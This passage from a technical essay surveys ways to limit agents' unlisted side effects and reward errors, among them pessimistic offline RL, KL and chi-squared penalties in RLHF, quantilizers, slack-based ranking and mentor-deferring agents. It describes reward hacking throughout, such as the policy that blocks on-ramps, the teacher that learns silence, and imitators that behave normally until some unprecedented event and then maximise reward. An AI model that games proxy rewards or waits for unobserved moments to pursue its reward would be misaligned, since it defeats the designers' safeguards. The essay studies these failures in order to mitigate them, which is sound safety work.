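| Hopper | 87.8 | 32.7 | 69.5 |
| Walker | 65.1 | 28.8 | 66.1 |
| All 12 datasets | 64.4 | 36.7 | 65.2 |

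A graded penalty with good settings matched the cut-off on average, even with the older data. The clearest case is the hopper dataset on which MOPO had scored far below copying. With the same kind of score, the search found settings of 12 networks instead of 7, a λ of 39 instead of 1 and imagined runs of 43 steps instead of 5. The result rose from 24.9 in the paper's rerun of MOPO to 105.8. Long plans in a learned model can therefore work if the penalty for uncertainty is high enough.

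A designer who can't experiment would have trouble finding such settings. The search took around 200 hours of computing per dataset and relied on knowing how well its candidates performed. Kidambi and colleagues likewise chose MOReL's settings by running policies in the real environment. In a more realistic test, Lu and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset, while an algorithm adjusted λ during training towards a fixed target. This approach averaged 49.0, higher than MOPO but well below the full search.

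### What disagreement actually measures

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the scores detect a model's errors. They trained policies without any penalty, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed the imagined transitions in the simulator. The test is demanding because it uses the errors that a planner exploits.

For the hopper, the rank correlation with true error was 0.73 for MOPO's score, 0.75 for MOReL's, and 0.79 for the ensemble standard deviation, which combines the networks' predicted spreads with the disagreement between their averages. For the half-cheetah, all three correlations were close to 0.6. Two other scores from the literature did much worse, and one of them had no correlation with true error for the half-cheetah. A planner that searches hard enough will find some of the errors that a score with a correlation of 0.6 misses.

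The right λ also depends on the choice of score. MOPO's and MOReL's scores both take a maximum over the networks, so adding networks tends to raise them. A λ that suits four networks may therefore be too strict for twelve.

Within a single imagined run, the errors came in spikes, and predictions could become accurate again after a bad one. This suggests that stopping at the first spike discards usable experience. Lu and colleagues propose a hybrid that penalizes individual transitions without ending the run, but they didn't build it.

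Their most important finding for unlisted changes is that the scores were good at detecting large prediction errors but noticeably worse at detecting states and actions far from anything recorded. The model predicted some transitions accurately even though they were unlike all the data. This helps the agent earn reward, since it can use what it has correctly worked out, but it is a defect in a whitelist because the agent may receive no penalty for a change that nobody has ever shown it.

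### Strong pessimism as a ban on leaving the data

Strong enough pessimism can work as a ban. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a sufficiently pessimistic offline learner approximately solves the constrained problem of maximising reward without ever leaving the data. This is the zero-visit constraint again, with "absent from the data" replacing "locked or unknown". The result covers both MOPO and MOReL in theory, but it assumes that the data include everything the best policy would do.

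The proof resembles the earlier argument about multipliers. A pessimistic learner has to do well under every reward function that agrees with the data, including one that subtracts a large λ for each step outside the data. A policy that does well under that function must rarely take such steps.

The researchers trained about 16,000 agents with five other algorithms, often with rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true reward. On some hopper and walker datasets, agents trained with two of the most pessimistic algorithms still learned to move well. A recording ends when one of these robots falls, so staying within the data means staying upright. The half-cheetah's recordings all have the same length, and there the agents with wrong rewards did at best about as well as agents that copied the recorded behavior. Wrong rewards also hurt performance when the data came from many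 different policies, because agents could stay within the data in several ways, most of them poor.

This may explain why MOReL beat the original MOPO by a wide margin on the two robots that can fall but lost on the one whose recordings never end early. For the first two, an unknown state is often the start of a fall. This explanation is only a guess, because the data and code also differed.

Li and colleagues then used the effect for safety. They took a benchmark in which some transitions carry a safety cost, deleted all of those from the dataset, and ran two ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The agents generally kept costs low, except in a group of tasks that involve moving in circles, where purpose-built methods also struggled. Deleting records makes the dataset very close to a whitelist, because pessimism discourages the agent from making the transitions the designer removed.

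### Planning for a worse world

A robust decision process handles uncertainty without a novelty score. The designer specifies a set of possible models around a best guess, and the agent maximises its reward under the worst of them. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) replaces this set with a graded penalty. An imagined adversary may pick any model, but its penalty grows as the model departs further from the best guess. A penalty of 0 inside a set and infinity outside it gives the original robust problem.

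Here, either a limit or a charge can apply to the adversary's changes to the model. A high charge makes the agent less cautious because it keeps those changes small.

Under one common penalty on the adversary, the agent replaces the average value of the next state with −(1/β)·log E[e^(−βV)], where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 0 otherwise. The average is 9. The formula gives 8.4 for β = 0.1 and 2.3 for β = 1, and it approaches the worst outcome, 0, as β grows.

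This protects the agent against bad luck as well as ignorance. But with the same β everywhere, an action recorded a million times is treated the same as one recorded twice if the best guess gives both the same odds. MOReL and MOPO apply caution where the data has gaps, which is closer to what a rule for unlisted transitions should do.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, from December 2025, drops the explicit penalty for uncertainty. Its method trains an agent with a memory to do well on average across many plausible models, and plans hundreds of steps ahead. The results generally match those of leading cautious methods, which weakens the claim that offline agents need such a penalty to earn good rewards. They are less reassuring about breakages, because an agent that maximises an average will accept some chance of a disaster if the other models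 predict enough reward.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) work on a robot safety filter, a program that overrides the robot's policy when its actions are leading towards a failure. Their filter treats unfamiliar predicted states as failures, in addition to the failures it has learned to recognise. This is closer to a ban than MOReL is, because the task reward doesn't affect whether the filter steps in. It still depends on a threshold for what counts as unfamiliar.

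### Familiar damage and unfamiliar help

All of these methods restrict transitions based on how poorly the agent can predict them, regardless of whether anyone objects to them. Suppose the delivery robot's records contain 1,000 trips through a vase and only two through a door. The networks agree perfectly about the vase, so its uncertainty is 0 and no value of λ will deter the robot from breaking it, but the penalty does apply to the harmless door. The penalty is working as intended, because its purpose is to prevent surprises and the robot can predict that the vase will break.

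The benchmarks can't reveal this problem because they score the reward the agent earns, and the simulated hopper's environment contains nobody else's property. Good scores for MOReL or MOPO show that caution about unknown transitions helped the agent with its own task.

Deleting the vase trips from the records, as Li and colleagues deleted unsafe transitions, would help only if the networks then disagreed about the vase. With no example of a breakage left, they might instead all predict that the robot rolls on as if the vase weren't there. This is a serious possibility because Lu and colleagues found that the scores often fail to reflect distance from the data. A designer who wants to prohibit breaking the vase would do better to keep those records and label them as forbidden.

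A whitelist can still use the method for estimating uncertainty as a supplement. A hard ban protects only against changes that the agent predicts correctly, and disagreement between networks is some sign that a prediction is unreliable. If the networks disagree about whether a shelf will hold, the robot has little basis for concluding that its plan will cause only listed changes. The difficulty of tuning also applies to a whitelist. In the hopper test, performance was worse with a cut-off that was too strict than with none, and the researchers could not determine the best threshold from the fixed dataset.

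## Which form of cost holds up when the reward is wrong

MOReL and MOPO guard against errors in an agent's model of the world, but both assume that the reward is correct. For language models, the reward is often the weaker part. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the language model is then trained to produce answers with high predicted scores. The predictions always contain errors, and training tends to find answers whose predicted scores are too high. Developers therefore usually add a penalty that grows as the language model departs from a trusted reference model, typically the same model before this stage of training.

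### What KL divergence measures

The standard cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let Q(x) be the probability that the reference model produces output x, and P(x) the probability that the trained model does. Then:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all outputs x

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is 0 if the two models behave identically, and infinite if the trained model ever produces an output that the reference never would. Training maximises the expected reward minus β·KL, where β has the same role as λ in earlier sections.

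A KL divergence penalty depends on how unusual the agent's behaviour is compared with a reference model's, not on how unusual the resulting state of the world is. Suppose the reference model for an office agent deletes a file in one session out of three. The trained agent can delete files equally often without penalty, even if one of them is the only copy of a contract. An oddly worded but harmless email may be penalised far more.

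The policy that maximises this objective is:

P(x) = Q(x)·exp(R(x)/β)/Z

R(x) is the reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) provides a principled justification for the KL penalty by treating the reference as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula and notes that it preserves the reference policy while tilting it exponentially towards reward. The exponential is harmful only when R(x) is wrong by a lot.

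### One overrated output

Suppose the reference model produces a certain output once in a million times. Training raises this to 1% and scales down all other outputs in proportion. The KL divergence is:

0.01·log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

Another possible cost is the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1

The rare output contributes 0.01²/0.000001 = 100, and the total is about 100. A designer could instead cap the ratio P(x)/Q(x). Here the ratio is 10,000, so any cap below that forbids the change.

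If the flawed reward overrates this output by 1,000, the model gains about 10 in average reward for 0.08 nats. The penalty outweighs that gain only if β exceeds about 120. Suppose every other output has a reward close to 0. With β at 50, the formula above gives the overrated output a probability of 99.8%. With β at 100, the probability is still about 2%, and the correct part of the reward has almost no effect. If one answer deserves 2 points more than another, the reward raises its probability relative to the other by only 2%.

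### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how small a penalty such gains can incur. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the reward as the true value of an output plus an error, and examine how quickly larger errors become rarer under the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

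If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policy exceeds any target for average reward while staying within any KL budget, however small. To construct one, give a total probability of c/t to the outputs with rewards above t. This raises the average reward by roughly c or more, and the KL cost falls towards zero as t grows. The table shows the costs for c = 10 and three values of t:

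| Rewards above t | New probability | KL, light tail (e^(−t)) | KL, heavy tail (1/t³) | Chi-squared, heavy tail (1/t³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

With a light tail, the penalty for the gain is about 10 nats at every t. With a heavy tail, the penalty is almost zero if the model produces enormously overrated outputs rarely enough. The chi-squared penalty rises as those outputs become rarer, at least for this tail.

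Kwa and colleagues prove that the result also holds for language models, where each step appends a known token and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true value is light-tailed, a KL near zero leaves its average almost unchanged. The reward can then grow without limit while the model is no better than its reference. This outcome is milder than the word "catastrophic" suggests, but it means training achieved nothing.

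The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL both keep growing, in which case the true value may grow too. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold KL at a target. Once the reward is large, making the overrated outputs more extreme raises the reward more than improving the ordinary ones does.

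### The case for KL

Kwa and colleagues also give the best theoretical defence of KL. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the average true value without limit, even though errors remain.

The reward models they examined appear to be light-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open models, and 16,000 outputs of the chat model Llama 2 with one of them. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The chat model was so unlikely to produce the best of these that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence from the chat model, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might have found worse cases, and a light-tailed reward suggests but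 does not prove that its error is light-tailed.

Independence is the less plausible assumption. Gao and colleagues (2023) found that optimising against small reward models for long enough lowers true quality, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike. In one of their examples, errors occur only for outputs of middling quality, so selecting harder for reward never produces outputs of better than middling quality.

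The same finding supports early stopping. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe Gao's curve as roughly quadratic, with true quality rising and then falling as optimisation continues. Training starts at the reference, where KL is 0, so a developer can stop near the peak of true quality. To do so, the developer needs some measure of true quality during training, such as new human judgments, because the reward keeps rising after quality starts to fall.

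### When the reference is itself a learned model

A small KL is reassuring only if the reference is safe. Cohen and colleagues point out that a language model merely imitates the people a developer trusts. Suppose those people never wire money to a stranger, but their imitator does so in one session out of 1,000. The KL from the people to the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual standard. A trained agent that behaves like the imitator has a KL of 0 from it. But the agent's KL from the people is infinite, because it sometimes wires money to strangers and they never do.

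This gets worse in unfamiliar situations. The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts the people well, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then maximises reward. No data can distinguish the two programs, because the event has never happened.

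The second program is longer than the first only by the code for recognising the event and maximising the reward. If that code takes Δ bits, the imitator gives the second program about 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore needs a total KL budget of at most about 0.69·Δ nats. If Δ were 1,000, the total would be at most about 693 nats. Over a million actions, that averages less than 0.001 nats per action, which a developer watching the average would probably ignore.

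More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows with the data more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. The language model Mixtral played both a teacher and a student in a written conversation. They trained the teacher to maximise how positive the student's replies sounded, according to a sentiment classifier, with the original Mixtral as the reference. They first used a fixed KL penalty per token, but the teacher either found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty or learned nothing. They then set a hard KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

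With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5, and many replies fit into one conversation when both sides are silent. The first few silences used much of the 20 nats. After that, the reference model assigned a high probability to continued silence, so each further one added very little to the total. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing pairs of transcripts, rated the untrained teacher above the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and above the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

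A KL budget of 10 nats lets a model always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. Lengthening the conversation at a fixed budget didn't make silence rarer, and at 20 nats it made silence more common. They conclude that developers should watch the total KL rather than the KL per token.

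This is good evidence that a model can switch to a simple pattern for a one-off KL penalty, after which its reference sustains the pattern. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising plans are simple enough to keep that penalty small, which the theorem also requires. A teacher staying silent is also much less serious than a catastrophe.

In theory, using a cautious imitator as the reference would fix the problem. This imitator would give each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the people it imitates gives it. With high probability, requiring the agent to stay close to this imitator is at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the people themselves. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet has a practical version for language models.

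### Chi-squared costs on visited states

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) changes both the formula and what it measures. It starts from a proxy reward whose correlation with the true reward is r across the states and actions that a reference policy visits. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed, and higher speeds go with shorter journeys under normal driving. But a policy that optimises speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps never reach their destinations.

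Their cost compares occupancy measures, the same discounted visit counts that the linear program for the hard ban uses. The agent maximises:

(average proxy reward) − λ·√χ², with λ = σ·√(1 − r²)

σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, and χ² measures how much the trained policy's visits differ from the reference's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward rises by more than λ·√χ², the true reward must also rise. With r = 0.8, λ is 0.6σ, so the guarantee applies only if the proxy reward rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations when χ² is 1, or by more than 6 when χ² is 100.

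The overrated output shows why this works. If the error is uncorrelated with the true reward, λ equals the standard deviation of the error under the reference, which is 1,000 × √0.000001 = 1. Raising the output to 1% gives a χ² of 100, so the charge is 1 × √100 = 10, which cancels the false gain of 10. But a designer would have trouble finding this λ, because 10,000 samples from the reference have only a 1% chance of including the overrated output, and without it the estimated error would be far too small.

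The bound applies only to policies that stay within the state-action pairs the reference policy visits. This is the zero-visit constraint again, with those pairs as the whitelist. Within them, the penalty per visit grows in proportion to how much more often the trained policy visits a pair than the reference does, whereas under KL it grows only with the logarithm of that ratio.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both changes on simulated traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing for diabetes and a small world in which a robot waters tomatoes. These are the median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better:

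| Cost | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No cost | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

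In the glucose task, measuring visited states mattered more than the choice of formula, because slightly smaller doses each look almost normal but together take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato task. In the pandemic task, KL on states alone did best, at −10.24, but its improvement was only about a fifth of what training on the true reward achieved.

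For a language model that gives single answers, costs on actions and on visited states are equivalent. In that setting, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a smaller gap than the variation between KL runs. The reference scored 16.37, and training without any cost scored 9.16. The researchers chose the best coefficient for each method by looking at the true reward. Chi-squared costs also tended to work over a wider range of coefficients, which may matter more to a designer who can't see the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework and objective.

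### Quantilizers: a cap on the probability ratio

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a hard limit as a counterpart to these costs. Her quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected reward, keeps the top actions that make up a fraction q of the reference distribution's probability, and picks one at random in proportion to its reference probability. A 0.1-quantilizer based on human behaviour picks from the top 10% of what a person might do.

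Write D(a) for the reference's probability of action a, and S(a) for the quantilizer's. Discarding all but a fraction q of the probability multiplies what is left by 1/q, so S(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm an action does, which the designer need not know. Then:

Σ S(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q)·Σ D(a)·c(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference's. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), relying on a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much expected harm as relying on the reference. This bound holds however large the error in the reward is, because it doesn't depend on the reward. A 0.1-quantilizer produces the one-in-a-million output at most once in 100,000 times, so the false gain is at most 0.01 instead of 10.

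The three limits therefore tolerate different errors. A KL limit bounds the false gain only if the errors have light tails. A chi-squared limit also works for heavier tails, as long as the variance is finite. With a tail of 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite, and the chi-squared divergence in the earlier construction also shrinks towards zero. A cap on the ratio needs only a finite average error. It also limits KL to log(1/q), which is 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. A KL limit does not cap the ratio, since the ratio reached 10,000 with a KL of only 0.08 nats.

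Limiting harm this way also limits performance. Suppose the reference finds an excellent plan once in 10,000 attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can choose it at most once in 100. Setting q to 0.0001 would let it choose the plan every time, but would also allow up to 10,000 times the reference's harm. The quantilizer has the highest expected reward of any strategy with the same cap, so no other algorithm can avoid this trade-off.

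Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identifies another loss, which is that a quantilizer may stop doing useful things that the reference policy may do but the reward omits. Suppose the omitted part of an action's value averages at least −k under the reference policy and never exceeds c. The quantilizer's true value can then fall short of its measured reward by up to k/q + (1 − q)·c/q. With q = 0.1 and k = 0.01, the maximum shortfall is 0.1 if c is 0, but 9.1 if c is 1. If the omitted value has no upper limit, only pure imitation of the reference policy keeps a guarantee.

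The bound also depends on the reference being fairly harmless. *When to use quantilization* explains this assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to include some failures in the reward, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make. If the reference does serious harm 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it every time. A learned reference that gives inhuman actions a small probability weakens the bound in proportion but doesn't remove it.

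The cap has to apply to the whole plan, because ten actions in a row, each with a ratio of up to 10, allow a ratio of up to 10 billion for the sequence. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, under an assumption about how costs at different times are related, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

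Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. In one task, the reward was for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised it fell over instead of hopping along. The quantilizers beat such maximisers on true performance in all three tasks, so they made the flawed rewards safer to use. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, which gives little reason to use those rewards rather than just imitate the demonstrations.

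A developer can get a similar guarantee from a KL penalty by limiting the reward. If rewards differ by at most B, the optimal policy never multiplies an output's probability by more than exp(B/β). With rewards clipped to a range of 10 and β at 5, the ratio is at most about 7.4, so the one-in-a-million output stays below eight in a million. Kwa and colleagues also recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards where they fit the task. Their counterexample is share trading, where profits are heavy-tailed and a system with clipped rewards could get the same reward for losing a lot as for losing everything.

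## Combining a ban, a graded cost and a request for permission

A designer doesn't have to treat every unlisted change alike. The same agent can face a ban on some changes and a charge for others, and it can ask a person about the rest. Existing designs divide the work in different ways:

| Design | Fixed in advance | What the agent may trade | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit with a charged margin | The largest change any plan may make | Smaller changes against reward | The designer |
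| Ranked objectives with slack | The most task reward the agent may give up | Task reward, up to that amount, for fewer side effects | The user, who sets the amount |
| Learned soft constraints | The demonstrations | Reward against penalties inferred from them | The people who give the demonstrations |
| Pessimism with a mentor | The share of its beliefs the agent must plan for | Reward among plans with a precedent | The mentor, for anything new |
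| Permission prompts | Which actions need approval | Nothing | The user, or a classifier in the user's place |

### A hard limit with a charged margin

Engineers often run chemical plants with model predictive control, in which a controller plans a few steps ahead and replans after each one. Li and Lee (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Postdecision State-Value Functions*, apply it to a simulated reactor whose feed drifts at random. Their main controller puts hard limits on the predicted states. An appendix shows how to soften one of them, an upper limit of 2.4 moles per litre on the product's concentration x₂. At each step of the plan, a slack variable ξ allows the concentration to exceed the limit:

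x₂ ≤ 2.4 + ξ, with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ ξ_max

The slack ξ adds ρ·ξ to the plan's cost, so the best plan uses only as much slack as it needs, and ξ equals the excess over 2.4. A plan can therefore exceed 2.4 with a penalty of ρ per unit, but it can't exceed 2.4 + ξ_max.

The delivery robot could have a hard limit of 4 on its novelty score and a penalty of λ per unit of novelty for plans within the limit. The limit rules out the vase plan, even if an error values that plan at 9,000. The choice among the crate, the door and the long way round then depends on λ, so the worst a badly chosen λ can do is make the robot move the crate. But the limit works only if the novelty score is accurate. If the vase were scored by its mass, at 0.5, the limit would allow the vase plan.

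Both the limit and the charge apply to predictions, and the controller plans as if no further disturbance will occur. Li and Lee warn that the disturbed plant may therefore violate the constraints. With ξ_max at 0.1, for example, the controller could plan for a concentration of 2.48, and a disturbance of 0.05 would take it past the outer limit of 2.5. The limit also covers the current state, so the next planning problem, as written, would have no solution. A designer who needs the limit to hold with a known probability has to leave a margin for disturbances or use a risk budget like those described earlier.

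Disturbances do enter the plan's cost in one place, a learned estimate of the costs that come after the plan ends. Li and Lee train this estimate on simulated runs with disturbances, and the softened version penalizes each violation in full, even beyond ξ_max. This discourages plans that tend to end in violations but doesn't forbid them.

The controller also adds κ times the estimate's standard deviation, which raises the cost it assigns to poorly explored states. With κ at 3, the squared tracking error was 81% lower on average than with a controller that ignored costs beyond the end of the plan. Improvement was less steady with κ at 0 or −3, but the researchers rejected worse controllers only in the runs with κ at 3, so the comparison favours that value. All these experiments used hard limits, so they support adding a charge for uncertainty within a ban but do not test the charged margin.

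### Ranking the task above side effects

A user may prefer to limit how much the safeguard can cost. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, rank the task first and side effects second. Let V* be the highest task reward any policy can earn, and let the slack δ be the most the user will give up:

minimise the expected side-effect penalty over policies π with V(π) ≥ V* − δ

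The user sets δ in units of task reward, such as minutes, and doesn't have to say how many minutes a vase is worth. For the delivery robot, V* is 9. If we use the novelty score as the side-effect penalty and break ties by reward, the slack gives:

| Slack δ | Chosen plan |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Go through the vase |
| 1 to just under 3 | Shove the crate aside |
| 3 to just under 7 | Open the door |
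| 7 or more | Take the long way round |

Under this rule, the robot can choose plans that it would not choose at any penalty scale. In the earlier example with the stiff door, where opening the door nets 3.5, the robot did not open it at any λ. Under this rule, it opens the door when δ is between 5.5 and 7.

The rule is much weaker than a ban when the reward is wrong. If an error makes the vase plan worth 9,000, V* becomes 9,000, and with a slack of 3 the robot must break the vase. Saisubramanian and colleagues intend the method for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, and designers should respect that limit.

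Their planner applies the slack one action at a time. In each state s, it keeps only the actions a that satisfy:

max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)·δ

As before, Q(s, a) is the largest discounted reward the agent can earn after taking action a, here from its task. The factor is 1 − γ because a loss of (1 − γ)δ at every step adds up to δ after discounting. Limiting the loss at each step is stricter than limiting it over the whole plan. With γ at 0.95, the rule allows a single detour that loses 3 units of reward only if δ is at least 60. With γ at 1, it allows no loss at all, so the table above uses the limit on the whole plan.

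To help the user choose the slack δ, the paper gives an algorithm that calculates how much reward a hard ban would lose. It finds the best policy for the task, disables every action with a side effect, and solves the problem again. The difference in reward is the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, which is 9 − 2 = 7 for the delivery robot. If the second problem has no solution, the algorithm returns infinity and the user has to pick a value. The agent uses as much slack as it needs for even a tiny reduction in side effects, so a user who accepts the computed value may give up a lot of reward to remove the last small side effect.

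The agent doesn't know the side effects in advance, so it learns penalties from feedback and uses a statistical model to estimate them for actions that nobody has judged. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this with two tasks on 15 by 15 grids. In one, the agent pushes a box and receives a penalty of 5 or 10 for crossing certain surfaces with it. In the other, a car that drives fast through a puddle splashes water, with a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is near and 5 otherwise. Driving slowly avoids the splash but doubles the cost of each move.

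The computed slack was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost. As the researchers raised the slack, δ, from 40% to 100% of the computed value, side effects tended to fall while the task's cost changed very little. They also created box-pushing problems in which every route had a side effect. A hard ban would rule out every plan in these problems, so they set the slack at 15% of the task's cost. Most kinds of feedback worked about as well as before, but feedback that marked every side effect as equally bad did worse, because the agent couldn't tell which were milder.

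The paper also tested a weighted penalty adapted from relative reachability. It performed poorly with a learned model of side effects, but with a perfect model it sometimes did almost as well as an agent that knew every side effect from the start. This suggests that errors in the learned model caused much of the poor performance, so the result is only weak evidence that ranking works better than weighting.

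### Penalties inferred from what people avoid

People often follow unwritten rules. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, infer such rules from behaviour. Suppose everyone who carries parcels through a building walks round a certain rug, although the direct route crosses it. The reward for fast delivery doesn't explain the detour, but a penalty for stepping on the rug would.

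The method needs a known task reward and a set of demonstrations. It assumes that people are exponentially more likely to take routes with a higher reward after subtracting penalties. It starts with a guess at the penalties, predicts how often people would cross the rug, and compares this with how often they cross it in the demonstrations. It then raises the penalty if the prediction is too high or lowers it if the prediction is too low, and repeats the process until the two roughly agree.

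The next step converts each penalty c into a probability that the transition is forbidden:

P(forbidden) = 1/(1 + exp(−(c − σ)/σ))

Here σ combines the standard deviations of the rewards with and without the learned penalties. A penalty equal to σ gives a probability of 50%, and a penalty of 3σ gives 88%. But a penalty of 0 still gives 27%, so it is safer to treat the result as a score than as a probability.

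A threshold on this score turns a graded cost into a ban. In a test where the true constraints were hard, Glazier and colleagues got the best results by banning anything that scored at least 0.6, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.4σ. The resulting behaviour matched the demonstrations about as well as that of an earlier method designed for hard constraints. Thresholds above 0.7 produced fewer false bans but missed too many real ones. A designer could also use two thresholds, banning anything above the higher one, penalizing anything below the lower one and asking the user about anything in between, although the paper doesn't test this.

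The method also worked in random grids where one action in ten failed. It almost never added a constraint that didn't exist, if we ignore errors of up to 20 percentage points in the score. Penalties learned in one grid helped the agent learn faster in another with a different layout. A designer could therefore reuse what the agent learned in one building if the same colours or features matter in the next.

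Glazier and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations can't reveal a forbidden area if no sensible route goes near it. Their method looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour, so it tends to leave such an area without a penalty. This reverses the default of a whitelist, where a change that nobody has demonstrated stays off the list. If a new planner discovers a goods lift that no person has used, the learned penalties provide no useful guidance on it.

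The agent must also weigh the learned rules against its task. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) compares ways to mix a policy that follows the rules with one that ignores them. A weighted average gives each action the probability w·p_task + (1 − w)·p_rules, where w is the weight on the task policy. If the task policy always breaks the vase and the other never does, an agent with w = 0.1 breaks it one time in ten. A mixture based on a psychological model of human choice reached the goal in fewer steps and with fewer violations than the weighted average. Neither method preserves a ban, because both can break a rule that the rule-following policy would keep.

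### Pessimism and a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that hands unfamiliar choices to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent assigns a probability to each of a set of possible models of the world and updates these probabilities as it observes more. At every step, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

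To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to its current beliefs. It then computes how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's best worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible.

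The main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

the agent never makes E happen for the first time, unless the mentor selects the action that does so. Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The constant c depends on E and compares the initial probability of a second model with w.

This second model matches the true one until E happens, and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until then, its probability stays at c times that of the true model, because both predict the same observations. If β is high enough, the model is always among those the agent considers, so any plan that causes E at once has a worst-case value of 0. The agent picks a plan with a higher worst-case value or, if there is none, lets the mentor act. The previous section described a similar pair of models, which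 no data could tell apart, as a danger in learned references, but here the ambiguity protects against E because the agent is pessimistic.

The designer doesn't have to describe E or know that it is bad, which is a large advantage over a list. But the agent has to be extremely cautious. Suppose w is 0.001 and c is 0.01. At β = 0.95, the bound is far below zero, so it provides no guarantee. A 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period under the mentor's control can raise w before the agent takes over. If w rises close to 1, β needs to be only about 0.9999.

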